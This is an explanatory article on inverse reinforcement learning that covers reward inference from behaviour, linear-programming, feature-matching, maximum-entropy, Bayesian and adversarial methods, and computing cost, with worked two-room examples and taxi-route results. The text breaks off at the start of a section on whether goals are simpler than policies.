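# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring goals from behaviour, and when a goal is simpler than the actions that serve it

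## What does inverse reinforcement learning start from, and what does it recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goal of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, from a record of its behaviour. The name also covers the methods that computer scientists have developed for this problem since about 2000. These methods express the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. The problem is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an engineer supplies the reward function and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

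Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice for tasks whose reward nobody knows how to write down. A reward for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks with no such obvious score. Driving is another. As The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, someone writing the reward by hand would have to list everything that matters on a road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recordings of people driving are much easier to get. The largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function describes how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance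 and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### From reward to behaviour

The forward and the inverse problem share one model of a task, the Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- The states s are the situations the agent can be in.
- The actions a are the things it can do there.
- The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Only the present state and action count, however the agent got there, and this is what "Markov" refers to.
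- The reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. Some versions use R(s, a), so that the number can depend on the action too.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for every step of delay.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state. To compare policies one needs to know how much reward each of them brings in over time, and the value function V(s) measures this. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy from then on:

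V(s) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s

The Q-function answers a slightly different question, namely how well the agent does if it takes some particular action a now and follows the policy only afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) V(s′))

A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value from any state. Its value function satisfies V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), which is Bellman's equation. When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and an agent that picks the action with the highest Q in every state behaves optimally. The forward problem is to find such a policy from the dynamics and reward.

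A world of two rooms, A and B, is small enough to solve by hand. At each step the agent presses one of two buttons: "stay" keeps it where it is and "switch" moves it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. Reward depends only on the room the agent is in, and for the moment let it be 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that sits in B for good collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. An agent that starts in A and switches at once gets nothing on the first step and then the same stream one step late, so 0.9 × 10 = 9. There are only four deterministic policies:

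| Button in A | Button in B | Value starting from A | Value starting from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch | stay | 9 | 10 |
| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| switch | switch | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| stay | switch | 0 | 1 |

The best policy from either room is to switch in A and stay in B. The Q-function shows how much value a single mistake loses. Pressing "stay" once in A and then following the best policy is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 9 for pressing "switch". Pressing "switch" once in B and then following the best policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, compared with 10 for "stay". Either mistake loses 0.9. Listing every policy quickly becomes impractical, since twenty states with two buttons each already allow more than a million policies. Real solvers work on Bellman's equation instead.

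### From behaviour to reward

Now suppose an observer knows the rooms, the buttons and the discount factor, but not the rewards R(A) and R(B). The observer watches a demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour serves as evidence) press "switch" in A and "stay" in B, and tries to infer the two rewards from those choices.

Suppose the demonstrator behaves optimally. Under this policy, V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). Pressing "switch" in A is the right choice only if starting the next step in B is at least as good as starting it in A, which requires 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), or R(B) ≥ R(A). The button pressed in B leads to the same condition. So even from a complete view of the behaviour, the observer can infer only that B is at least as good as A.

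Many different rewards would make the same behaviour optimal. In the two-room example, rewards of 0 and 1 fit the behaviour, as do 0 and 5, or −3 and 0. Rewards of 0 in both rooms also fit, because then no button is better than another. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper that set up the problem in this form, calls this degeneracy. An inverse method therefore needs some principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

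Inferring goals from behaviour also requires knowing the dynamics, that is, what each action does. If the buttons were wired the wrong way round, so that "switch" kept the agent in place and "stay" moved it, a demonstrator who pressed "switch" in A and "stay" in B would remain in A and leave B. The same presses would then imply that A is at least as good as B. The inference also requires an assumption about how well the demonstrator chooses, and the calculation above used the strongest one, that it never makes a mistake.

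Observers seldom see a whole policy. They usually see a trace, which is a sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. If a demonstrator starts in B and presses "stay" for as long as anyone watches, the trace contains nothing about room A. The inequality still follows, because an optimal agent would have left B if A were better. Unless the demonstrator is indifferent between the rooms, the observer can also predict that it would press "switch" in A, even though nobody has seen it there.

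### Copying the actions directly

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations more directly, without inferring a reward. It treats the demonstrator's states as inputs and its actions as correct answers, and uses supervised learning to fit a policy to these pairs. The policy can be a neural network, a decision tree or another type of model. This method doesn't require a model of the dynamics or an assumption that the demonstrator is acting well. In the two-room world, the resulting policy is a table with one entry for each room. If the trace never leaves B, the entry for A is blank.

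The best-known early case is ALVINN, a driving system that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recounts how Pomerleau drove a vehicle while recording coarse camera images and the steering angle at each moment, then trained a small neural network to produce a steering angle from a new image.

Bagnell also explains how cloning typically fails. A cloned driver occasionally steers a little differently from the human. The car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the images look unlike most of the training data, so another error becomes more likely. If the learner errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's own states, we might hope for about Tε mistakes over T decisions, but plain cloning only guarantees a bound of the order of T²ε. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the hoped-for result is about one mistake, while the worst case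 is a run that goes wrong nearly from the start. In a driving video game, a cloned policy failed three or four times a lap, and more training data did not fix this. When the learner drove and a teacher supplied the correct steering angle for the states it reached, failures fell close to zero with the same number of examples. This method is still a form of copying, but it requires a teacher who is available to correct the learner.

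### Predicting, matching and understanding

People fit models to behaviour for different purposes, and a method that works for one purpose can fail for another.

Someone forecasting traffic needs a model that predicts what the demonstrator will actually do, including mistakes. Cloning trains such a model directly, but a reward function can also be inferred first and then used to predict actions.

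An engineer building a robot more often wants to match the demonstrator's performance, which means collecting as much of the demonstrator's reward as the demonstrator does. Suppose the two-room world had a third button, "jump", which also moves the agent to the other room. A learner that presses "jump" in A does exactly as well as the demonstrator but mispredicts the demonstrator's action every time. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to match performance. Their algorithm guesses at reward functions along the way, and they acknowledge that it "may never recover the expert's reward function" (the "expert" is the demonstrator). They show that the resulting policy's performance, measured by that unknown reward function, is still close to the demonstrator's.

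Learning what the demonstrator wants is more demanding. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treat it as a separate task from learning a policy, and give preference elicitation as a case where the rewards are worth knowing for their own sake. Suppose the true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B, and a learner infers 0 and 5. It presses the same buttons as the demonstrator and performs just as well. Now suppose each press of the "switch" button subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. Leaving A is worth 9 to the demonstrator, so it will accept a penalty of up to 9, while the learner will accept up to 45. At a penalty of 20, the demonstrator stays in A and the learner switches to B, a difference nobody could have predicted from the original behaviour.

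Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) similarly separate three questions about the same demonstrations: whether one can recover the reward, use that reward to find a good policy, or learn the policy directly. Being able to learn the policy directly does not settle whether one can recover the reward or use it to find a good policy.

### Where the problem came from

In 1964, before the problem had its current name, the control theorist Kalman started from a control law, a fixed rule for steering a machine, and asked for every measure of performance by which that law is optimal. Kalman solved the problem for cases where the machine and the law are both linear, there is a single control variable, and the goal is to minimise a quadratic loss, which serves as a reward with its sign reversed. In these cases, a stable law is optimal exactly when its "return difference", a quantity engineers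 already used to judge how well feedback suppresses variation in a machine's components, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. A stable law that fails this test is optimal for no loss of this kind, so Kalman's problem sometimes has no solution, whereas the two-room world always has at least the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere. Boyd and colleagues extended the analysis to the general linear-quadratic case in 1994.

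*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the question to machine learning under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Economists had by then spent a decade estimating preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first formulation for Markov decision processes and two reasons for wanting a solution.

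One reason is scientific. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn, and such a model needs a reward function, which nobody can observe. A biologist can record which flowers a bee visits, but not how it weighs nectar against flight distance. Psychologists later applied the same idea to people, treating the inference of a person's goal as planning in reverse.

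The other reason is to build capable agents. Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward instead of cloning the behaviour because the reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. They also called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The McGill slides list this second statement as a presupposition of the approach, which seems right, since Ng and Russell claim only that the reward is "often" simpler. The two-room world is an exception, because its reward and its policy are both tables with two entries. The slides make the claim chiefly for tasks that involve planning, where one destination can account for many separate turns, but even there it has to be tested case by case.

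The word "transferable" is easier to justify. Arora and Doshi argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over and at most needs extending to new states. In the example of the miswired buttons, an agent that has copied the presses "switch in A, stay in B" will get stuck in A after the rewiring and collect nothing more, but one that has learned that B is the better room can work out the new presses, provided it knows about the rewiring.

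Bagnell finds the newer phrase "inverse reinforcement learning" "somewhat misleading" and prefers "inverse optimal control", which also keeps the link to Kalman. In reinforcement learning proper, the agent does not know the dynamics and has to discover them by acting. Methods that infer a reward typically take the dynamics as known, so the problem they invert is optimal control. Teaching at the University of Washington still follows Bagnell's usage, with a chart that sorts methods by whether the learner has a model of the dynamics, a reward and access to an expert. His objection fits the two-room calculation, which required knowing what each button does. It applies less to a more recent group of methods that Rawat and Rust describe as model-free, because these work from recorded transitions and never estimate the dynamics.

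## How is a reward worked out from observed behaviour?

In the two-room world, the demonstrator's behaviour showed only that R(B) ≥ R(A). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* generalises this inequality to any finite number of states and actions. Many rewards satisfy the general form, and later methods differ mainly in how they choose among those rewards and how much computing they need.

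### The Ng-Russell condition

The condition assumes an observer who knows the dynamics and sees the demonstrator's whole policy. To keep the notation short, let the actions carry different labels in different states, so that a₁ always means "whatever the demonstrator does here". The demonstrator's policy is then to take a₁ everywhere, and it is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

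(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

- R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state.
- P_a₁ is a square table of probabilities. Its row for state s gives the chance of landing in each state after taking a₁ in s. P_a is the same table for action a.
- (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ turns rewards into values. The value of the demonstrator's policy satisfies V = R + γP_a₁V, and solving this for V gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.) The inverse equals the series I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, in which each term adds the rewards one step further ahead.
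- (P_a₁ − P_a) compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. Multiplied by V, it gives the advantage of a₁ in each state, measured by the average value of the next state.

The inequality has to hold in every row, which means in every state.

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition from Bellman's equation by requiring that no action have a higher Q-value than a₁. R(s) cancels from the comparison because it is the same whichever action the agent takes, which leaves P_a₁V ≥ P_aV. With twenty states and two actions, the observer checks twenty linear inequalities instead of comparing the demonstrator's policy with more than a million others.

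In the two rooms the demonstrator switches in A and stays in B, so a₁ leads to B from either room. The other action, a₂, leads to A from either room. With room A in the first column, both rows of P_a₁ are (0, 1) and both rows of P_a₂ are (1, 0). For γ = 0.9:

- I − 0.9P_a₁ has the rows (1, −0.9) and (0, 0.1).
- Its inverse has the rows (1, 9) and (0, 10).
- Multiplying the inverse by R gives V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B).
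- Both rows of P_a₁ − P_a₂ are (−1, 1), so both rows of the condition require V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0.

Substituting the values gives 10R(B) − R(A) − 9R(B) ≥ 0, or R(B) ≥ R(A), as before.

The degenerate reward of zero everywhere also passes, in this world and every other, and so does any other constant reward.

### Choosing a reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell's way of choosing is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The left-hand side of the condition gives, for each state, the gap between a₁ and each rival action. The program looks for the R that maximises

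(sum over states of the gap to the closest rival) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|)

subject to the condition itself and to a cap on the size of any single reward. The gap term favours rewards under which even the second-best action is clearly worse than the demonstrator's. Without the cap the program would have no solution, since doubling the reward doubles every gap. The penalty, whose weight λ the user sets, pushes the reward of most states to exactly zero, and The Gradient's article shows the estimated reward getting simpler as λ rises.

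In the two-room example, much of the answer comes from these preferences. With a cap of 1, the program maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). The solution is −1 in A and 1 in B for any λ below 2, but above 2 the penalty outweighs the gaps and the solution is the degenerate reward again, zero in both rooms. The behaviour fits 0 in A and 1 in B just as well as −1 and 1. Ng and Russell acknowledge this and call their criteria "natural heuristics".

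Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different program, which requires every gap to be at least 1 and then minimises the sum of |R(s)|. This rules out a reward of zero in every state, but it doesn't always produce a single answer. In the two rooms, the smallest possible sum is 1, and the rewards 0 and 1, −1 and 0, and −0.5 and 0.5 all reach it. The program also works only if some reward makes the demonstrator's action strictly better than every alternative in every state. If the best available reward leaves a tie, even the smallest error in the estimated dynamics can reverse the inequality, and no finite amount of data is enough to prevent that.

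### Matching feature expectations

Assigning a separate reward to every state is impractical for a task like motorway driving, where no two moments are exactly alike. Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a short list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just collided or whether it is in the middle lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The observer knows the features but not the weights w, and no longer needs the whole policy, only recorded runs.

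With a reward of this form, the value of a policy π depends on its behaviour only through its feature expectations, the discounted average amount of each feature that it collects:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, so that value = w · μ(π)

If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then for every weight vector w of length at most 1, the learner's value is within ε of the demonstrator's. The algorithm can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without recovering the true reward.

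Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Let the two features record whether the agent is in A and whether it is in B, and let every run start in A. The demonstrator spends one step in A and the rest in B, so its feature expectations are (1, 9). If the algorithm starts from the policy that always presses "stay", with feature expectations (10, 0), step 2 gives weights of −0.71 and 0.71 and a margin of 12.7. The demonstrator's policy is optimal for those weights, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops, with these weights as its final estimate of the reward.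 Any other weights that favoured B would also have made the demonstrator's policy optimal.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine (a standard classifier) uses to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs only a geometric projection. This version converged slightly faster on simulated 128 by 128 grids, where every action had a 30 per cent chance of failing and producing a random move. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, performance worsens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

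The algorithm returns a collection of policies. The user can test them and pick one, or mix them by choosing one at random, with set weights, at the start of each run. Mixing can produce odd behaviour when the demonstrator makes mistakes. For example, a demonstrator that starts in A and lands in B on 90 per cent of its moves, wherever it is, has feature expectations of (1.9, 8.1). A mixture that goes to B and stays there in 90 per cent of runs, and never leaves A in the rest, has the same feature expectations. If the true reward has the assumed form, the two collect the same amount on average, but the mixture is a poor prediction of what the demonstrator will do next.

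### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that feature matching offers no way to choose among such mixtures. Their remedy comes from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as noncommittal as possible about everything the features leave open. For a world without chance events this gives

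P(path) proportional to exp(θ · f)

where f is the total of each feature along the path and θ holds the reward weights. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The inputs are again recorded paths, features and the dynamics. The fitting procedure finds the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable, and returns it with a single, partly random policy. Each step adjusts θ in the direction of the demonstrator's average features minus those the current model predicts. If real drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Adjustment stops when the two averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still applies. When the dynamics involve no chance, the optimisation problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the global one.

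Degenerate rewards are mostly ruled out. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all paths of the same length equally likely, so it fits only a demonstrator that moves at random.

Random dynamics need more care. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment. Maximising it would favour actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes merely because they are uncertain. The 2008 paper avoided the problem with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. The resulting policy satisfies three equations:

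- Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of V(s′))
- V(s) = ln(sum over a of exp Q(s, a))
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The only change from Bellman's equation is that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the ordinary maximum. An agent that follows this policy is softmax-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. When there are no chance events, the causal version and the 2008 version are the same.

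The reward weights are Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalty weights on violations of each feature-matching constraint. Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret these multipliers as a reward, because the resulting equations closely resemble Bellman's. Economists derive the same equations by assuming that the agent always chooses optimally, but that its payoffs include random shocks the observer cannot see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent follows exactly this softmax policy. The randomness in the equations can therefore represent either the demonstrator's mistakes or the observer's ignorance.

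### The two rooms with a fallible demonstrator

When we assumed the demonstrator was perfectly rational, its behaviour in the two rooms showed only which room was better. The behaviour of a softmax-rational demonstrator also shows how much better that room is. Suppose 90 per cent of its moves end in B, from either room, and γ is still 0.9.

1. The agent in room s can go to B, with Q(s, to B) = R(s) + 0.9V(B), or to A, with Q(s, to A) = R(s) + 0.9V(A).
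2. The odds of going to B rather than A are exp(Q(s, to B)) divided by exp(Q(s, to A)). Taking logarithms, and noting that R(s) cancels, ln(odds) = 0.9(V(B) − V(A)).
3. Nine moves in ten end in B, so the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and 0.9(V(B) − V(A)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197.
4. The soft value of a room is V(s) = R(s) + ln(exp(0.9V(A)) + exp(0.9V(B))). The logarithm is the same for both rooms, because both offer the same two destinations. Subtracting gives V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A).
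5. Therefore R(B) − R(A) = ln 9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.44.

Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the agent's choice probabilities, so behaviour can determine only the difference between the rewards. The value 2.44 also depends on a convention, used in the equations above, that sets the amount of randomness in the agent's choices to one standard unit. Behaviour alone can't distinguish strong preferences with noisy choices from weak preferences with steadier choices.

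The more consistently a demonstrator reaches B, the stronger its calculated preference for B. If it reached B on 99 per cent of its moves, the estimated reward difference would be ln 99 / 0.9 ≈ 5.11. If it never failed, the estimate would grow without limit. That is odd, because such a demonstrator might prefer B only slightly but press buttons very reliably.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modelled the road network as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 states (road segments) and over 900,000 actions (possible turns from one segment to another). They used the same reward weights for every trip, although each trip had its own destination. The 22 features recorded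 a route's mileage by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind.

The traces yielded about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained the models on a fifth of the remainder and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end points.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
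|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Softmax at each junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax at each junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats all others by a margin. It works poorly when drivers' choices are too inconsistent for any such reward to exist. The softmax model chooses a road at each junction with probability proportional to the exponential of the best value obtainable after taking it. This resembles maximum entropy but treats branching differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. One leaves at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. The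 softmax model gives the first route half the probability and the other two a quarter each, whereas maximum entropy gives every route a third.

The improvements on all three measures were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. On distance matched, most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning drivers' costs at all, since even the simpler softmax model gained more than 5 percentage points and maximum entropy added about one more. Its advantage is clearer in the last column, where the difference of 1.06 means that it typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability. The comparison didn't include a policy fitted directly to the drivers' turns, so it shows which way of inferring a reward works best on these data, but not whether inferring one beats behaviour cloning.

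### A distribution over rewards

All the methods so far settle on one reward, or on one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep many candidates and attach a probability to each. The user supplies a prior, which expresses how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the demonstrator act. The demonstrations then update it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) proportional to P(R) × (product over observed moves of P(a | s, R))

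They calculate the probability of a single move with the same softmax rule that Ziebart and colleagues later tested junction by junction on taxi routes. In the two-room example, this rule gives the same result as the maximum-entropy calculation, so a difference of 2.44 again means that 90 per cent of moves end in B.

Suppose an observer considers three values for R(B) − R(A) equally plausible: 0, 2.44 and 5.11. With these values, the demonstrator would reach B on 50, 90 and 99 per cent of its moves respectively. The observer then sees nine of ten moves end in B. The probability of a given sequence of this kind is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 under the first value, 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 under the second and 0.99⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.009 under the third. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 2, 79 and 19 per cent. If ninety of a hundred moves ended in B, the posterior probability of 5.11 would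 be less than one in a million.

If all ten moves had ended in B, maximum likelihood would have made the estimated difference infinite. The Bayesian observer would have put about 72 per cent probability on 5.11 and 28 per cent on 2.44. This is a more sensible conclusion from ten observations, though it depends on which candidates the prior allowed. When the data cannot distinguish two rewards, the prior alone determines their relative weight, but the posterior at least shows that uncertainty.

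Real problems have far too many candidate rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, therefore takes a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. This technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, works for a posterior of any shape, but it needs a great many steps.

### Adversarial training

In a robot-control task with continuous positions and speeds, nobody can list all paths or solve the soft Bellman equations exactly. Some methods from 2016 onwards replace the exact calculation with two models trained against each other.

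Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, keeps the maximum-entropy model but represents the reward with a neural network. The constant that makes the path probabilities sum to 1 is hard to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible path. The method instead estimates the constant from paths generated by a second model, called a policy, and corrects for how often the policy produces each one. Training alternates between adjusting the reward, so that demonstrated paths score higher relative to generated ones, and improving the policy a little under the current reward. It produces both a reward network and a policy. The choice among rival rewards still depends on the maximum-entropy model, and also on the network's design and regularisation.

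Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also in 2016. It requires demonstrations and an environment in which the learner can practise. A classifier called the discriminator is trained to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator instead of the learner, and the learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The useful output is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half for every pair, and this constant contains no information about the goal. GAIL therefore does not choose among rival rewards or show what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

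Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, changes the discriminator so that a reward survives. It has the fixed form exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f is a learned function and π is the learner's current policy. At the point where the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, f must equal ln π(a | s). That alone would only describe the behaviour over again. So AIRL builds f from two parts:

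f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward and depends only on the state, while h accounts for differences in long-run value. In both rooms, f for going to B minus f for going to A is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9. By the formula, that difference is also 0.9(h(B) − h(A)), so h(B) − h(A) ≈ 2.44. For the move to B, g(s) − h(s) = ln 0.9 − 0.9h(B), which is the same number in both rooms. So g(B) − g(A) equals h(B) − h(A), about 2.44, and AIRL recovers the same reward difference as the soft Bellman equations.

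This depends on strong conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state and that actions have no random outcomes. How well AIRL's rewards carry over to changed environments is a separate empirical question. The approach has scaled well. Gleave and Toyer report that guided cost learning and AIRL both work on continuous control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, whereas by 2022 Bayesian methods had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete ones.

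### Computing cost

Ng and Russell's basic linear program doesn't need to plan, because it starts from a known policy and only checks rewards against it. Most later methods have to solve the planning problem repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng's method computes an optimal policy in each round, and their bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features and with the square of the precision demanded. Maximum causal entropy solves the soft Bellman equations before every adjustment of the weights. Standard Bayesian methods need the Q-values of every candidate reward they evaluate, which can mean solving the planning problem thousands of times, according to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

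One remedy is to reduce the computation in each round. The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues use an algorithm that avoids listing them. It works backwards from the end of the journey, adding up the exponentiated reward available from each state, and turns these sums into a probability for each action. It then works forwards from the start to calculate the frequency of expected visits to each state under the model. The next adjustment of θ requires only these frequencies. For the taxi data, they also limited the comparison to a class of reasonably good paths, which sped up the calculation considerably. The adversarial methods save time by improving the policy only a little between updates of the reward or discriminator, rather than finishing the planning each time.

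Another remedy is to calculate rewards from Q-values, which takes only a subtraction, rather than Q-values from rewards, which requires planning. The subtraction comes from rearranging Bellman's equation as R(s) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of V(s′)). The method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore takes its random walk through Q-values and calculates the reward at each step. The simpler steps also make it easy to compute gradients, which steer the walk towards probable regions. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems, and it was the first Markov chain Monte Carlo method for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in continuous state spaces. Kim, Zhang and colleagues return to linear programming in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, now for recorded data and without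 assuming a particular model of how the demonstrator decides.

The 2025 reduction to classification and regression goes furthest, since it removes the search for an optimal policy altogether. Its starting point is a reward that explains any softmax-rational behaviour perfectly, namely the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, u(s, a) = ln π(a | s). Under this reward the soft value of every state is zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead, and choosing by immediate reward alone reproduces π exactly. It is a trivial answer, but every other reward that fits differs from it only by a shaping term, an adjustment based on the change in some function of the state. To pick one of them, the user states a normalisation, for example that a reference action such as "do nothing" earns zero in every state. The procedure then has three steps:

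1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities as u. This is behaviour cloning.
2. Estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking a once and the reference action ever after, with u as the reward. Start from Q = 0, compute the target u(s, a) + γQ(s′, reference) for each recorded move, fit a regression to the targets, and repeat.
3. Subtract: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, reference).

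Step 2 evaluates one fixed policy, which is a linear problem. In the two rooms, we can use going to A as the reference action. Then u is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for going to B and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303 for going to A. Always going to A has a value of −2.303 × 10 = −23.03. Going to B once and then always to A has a value of −0.105 + 0.9 × (−23.03) = −20.83. The difference is 2.20, so each move to B has a reward of 2.20 and each move to A has a reward of 0. This agrees with the earlier answer, because the reward of 2.44 for being in B arrives one step after the move and is discounted to 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20.

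In simulations with a known reward, the new method did better than DeepPQR. DeepPQR is an earlier method that also relies on a reference action, but it learns one of its components only from the moves in which the demonstrator took that action. With 200 recorded runs in which that action was rare, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.91 for the new method and 2.60 for DeepPQR, and the new method took 29 per cent less time to run. With 2,500 runs and a more common reference action, the errors were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.60. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5.

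These timings don't measure the saving over methods that plan inside every update, because DeepPQR doesn't do that either. In the timed comparison, both methods also took their estimate of the demonstrator's policy from AIRL, so the pipeline involved more than classification and regression. Another experiment in the same paper used behaviour cloning for that step. The approach is also less reliable when behaviour is nearly deterministic, because the logarithm of a probability close to zero is very sensitive to small errors, and an action that the demonstrator never takes has no finite logarithm.

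For some purposes, the classifier is enough. As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, u gives the same differences in value between policies as the normalised reward. Starting from A, always going to B scores 21.97 higher than always going to A under u, and 9 × 2.44 ≈ 21.97 higher under the inferred room rewards. Recovering a reward beyond u matters only for interpreting the reward itself, or for predicting what the demonstrator would do under different dynamics or a different discount factor.

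## When is a goal simpler than the actions that serve it?

The claim that a reward describes a task more simply than a policy has travelled through the literature mostly as a premise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write that the reward is usually much more succinct, "especially in planning tasks". They cite Abbeel and Ng, who in turn call it a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. Whether the claim is true depends on what "simpler" means, and people use the word in three ways:

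- A goal can be shorter to write down than the policy.
- A goal can come from a smaller set of candidates, so that a learner has fewer possibilities to rule out.
- A goal can be cheaper to compute, because judging how good a situation is takes less calculation than deciding what to do in it.

A goal can be simpler in one of these ways without being simpler in the others. A random table of 20,000 bits is long to write down, but a learner who knows it is one of two such tables can identify it from one yes-or-no answer. A few lines of code can specify a calculation that no computer will ever finish.

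### A grid with one goal cell

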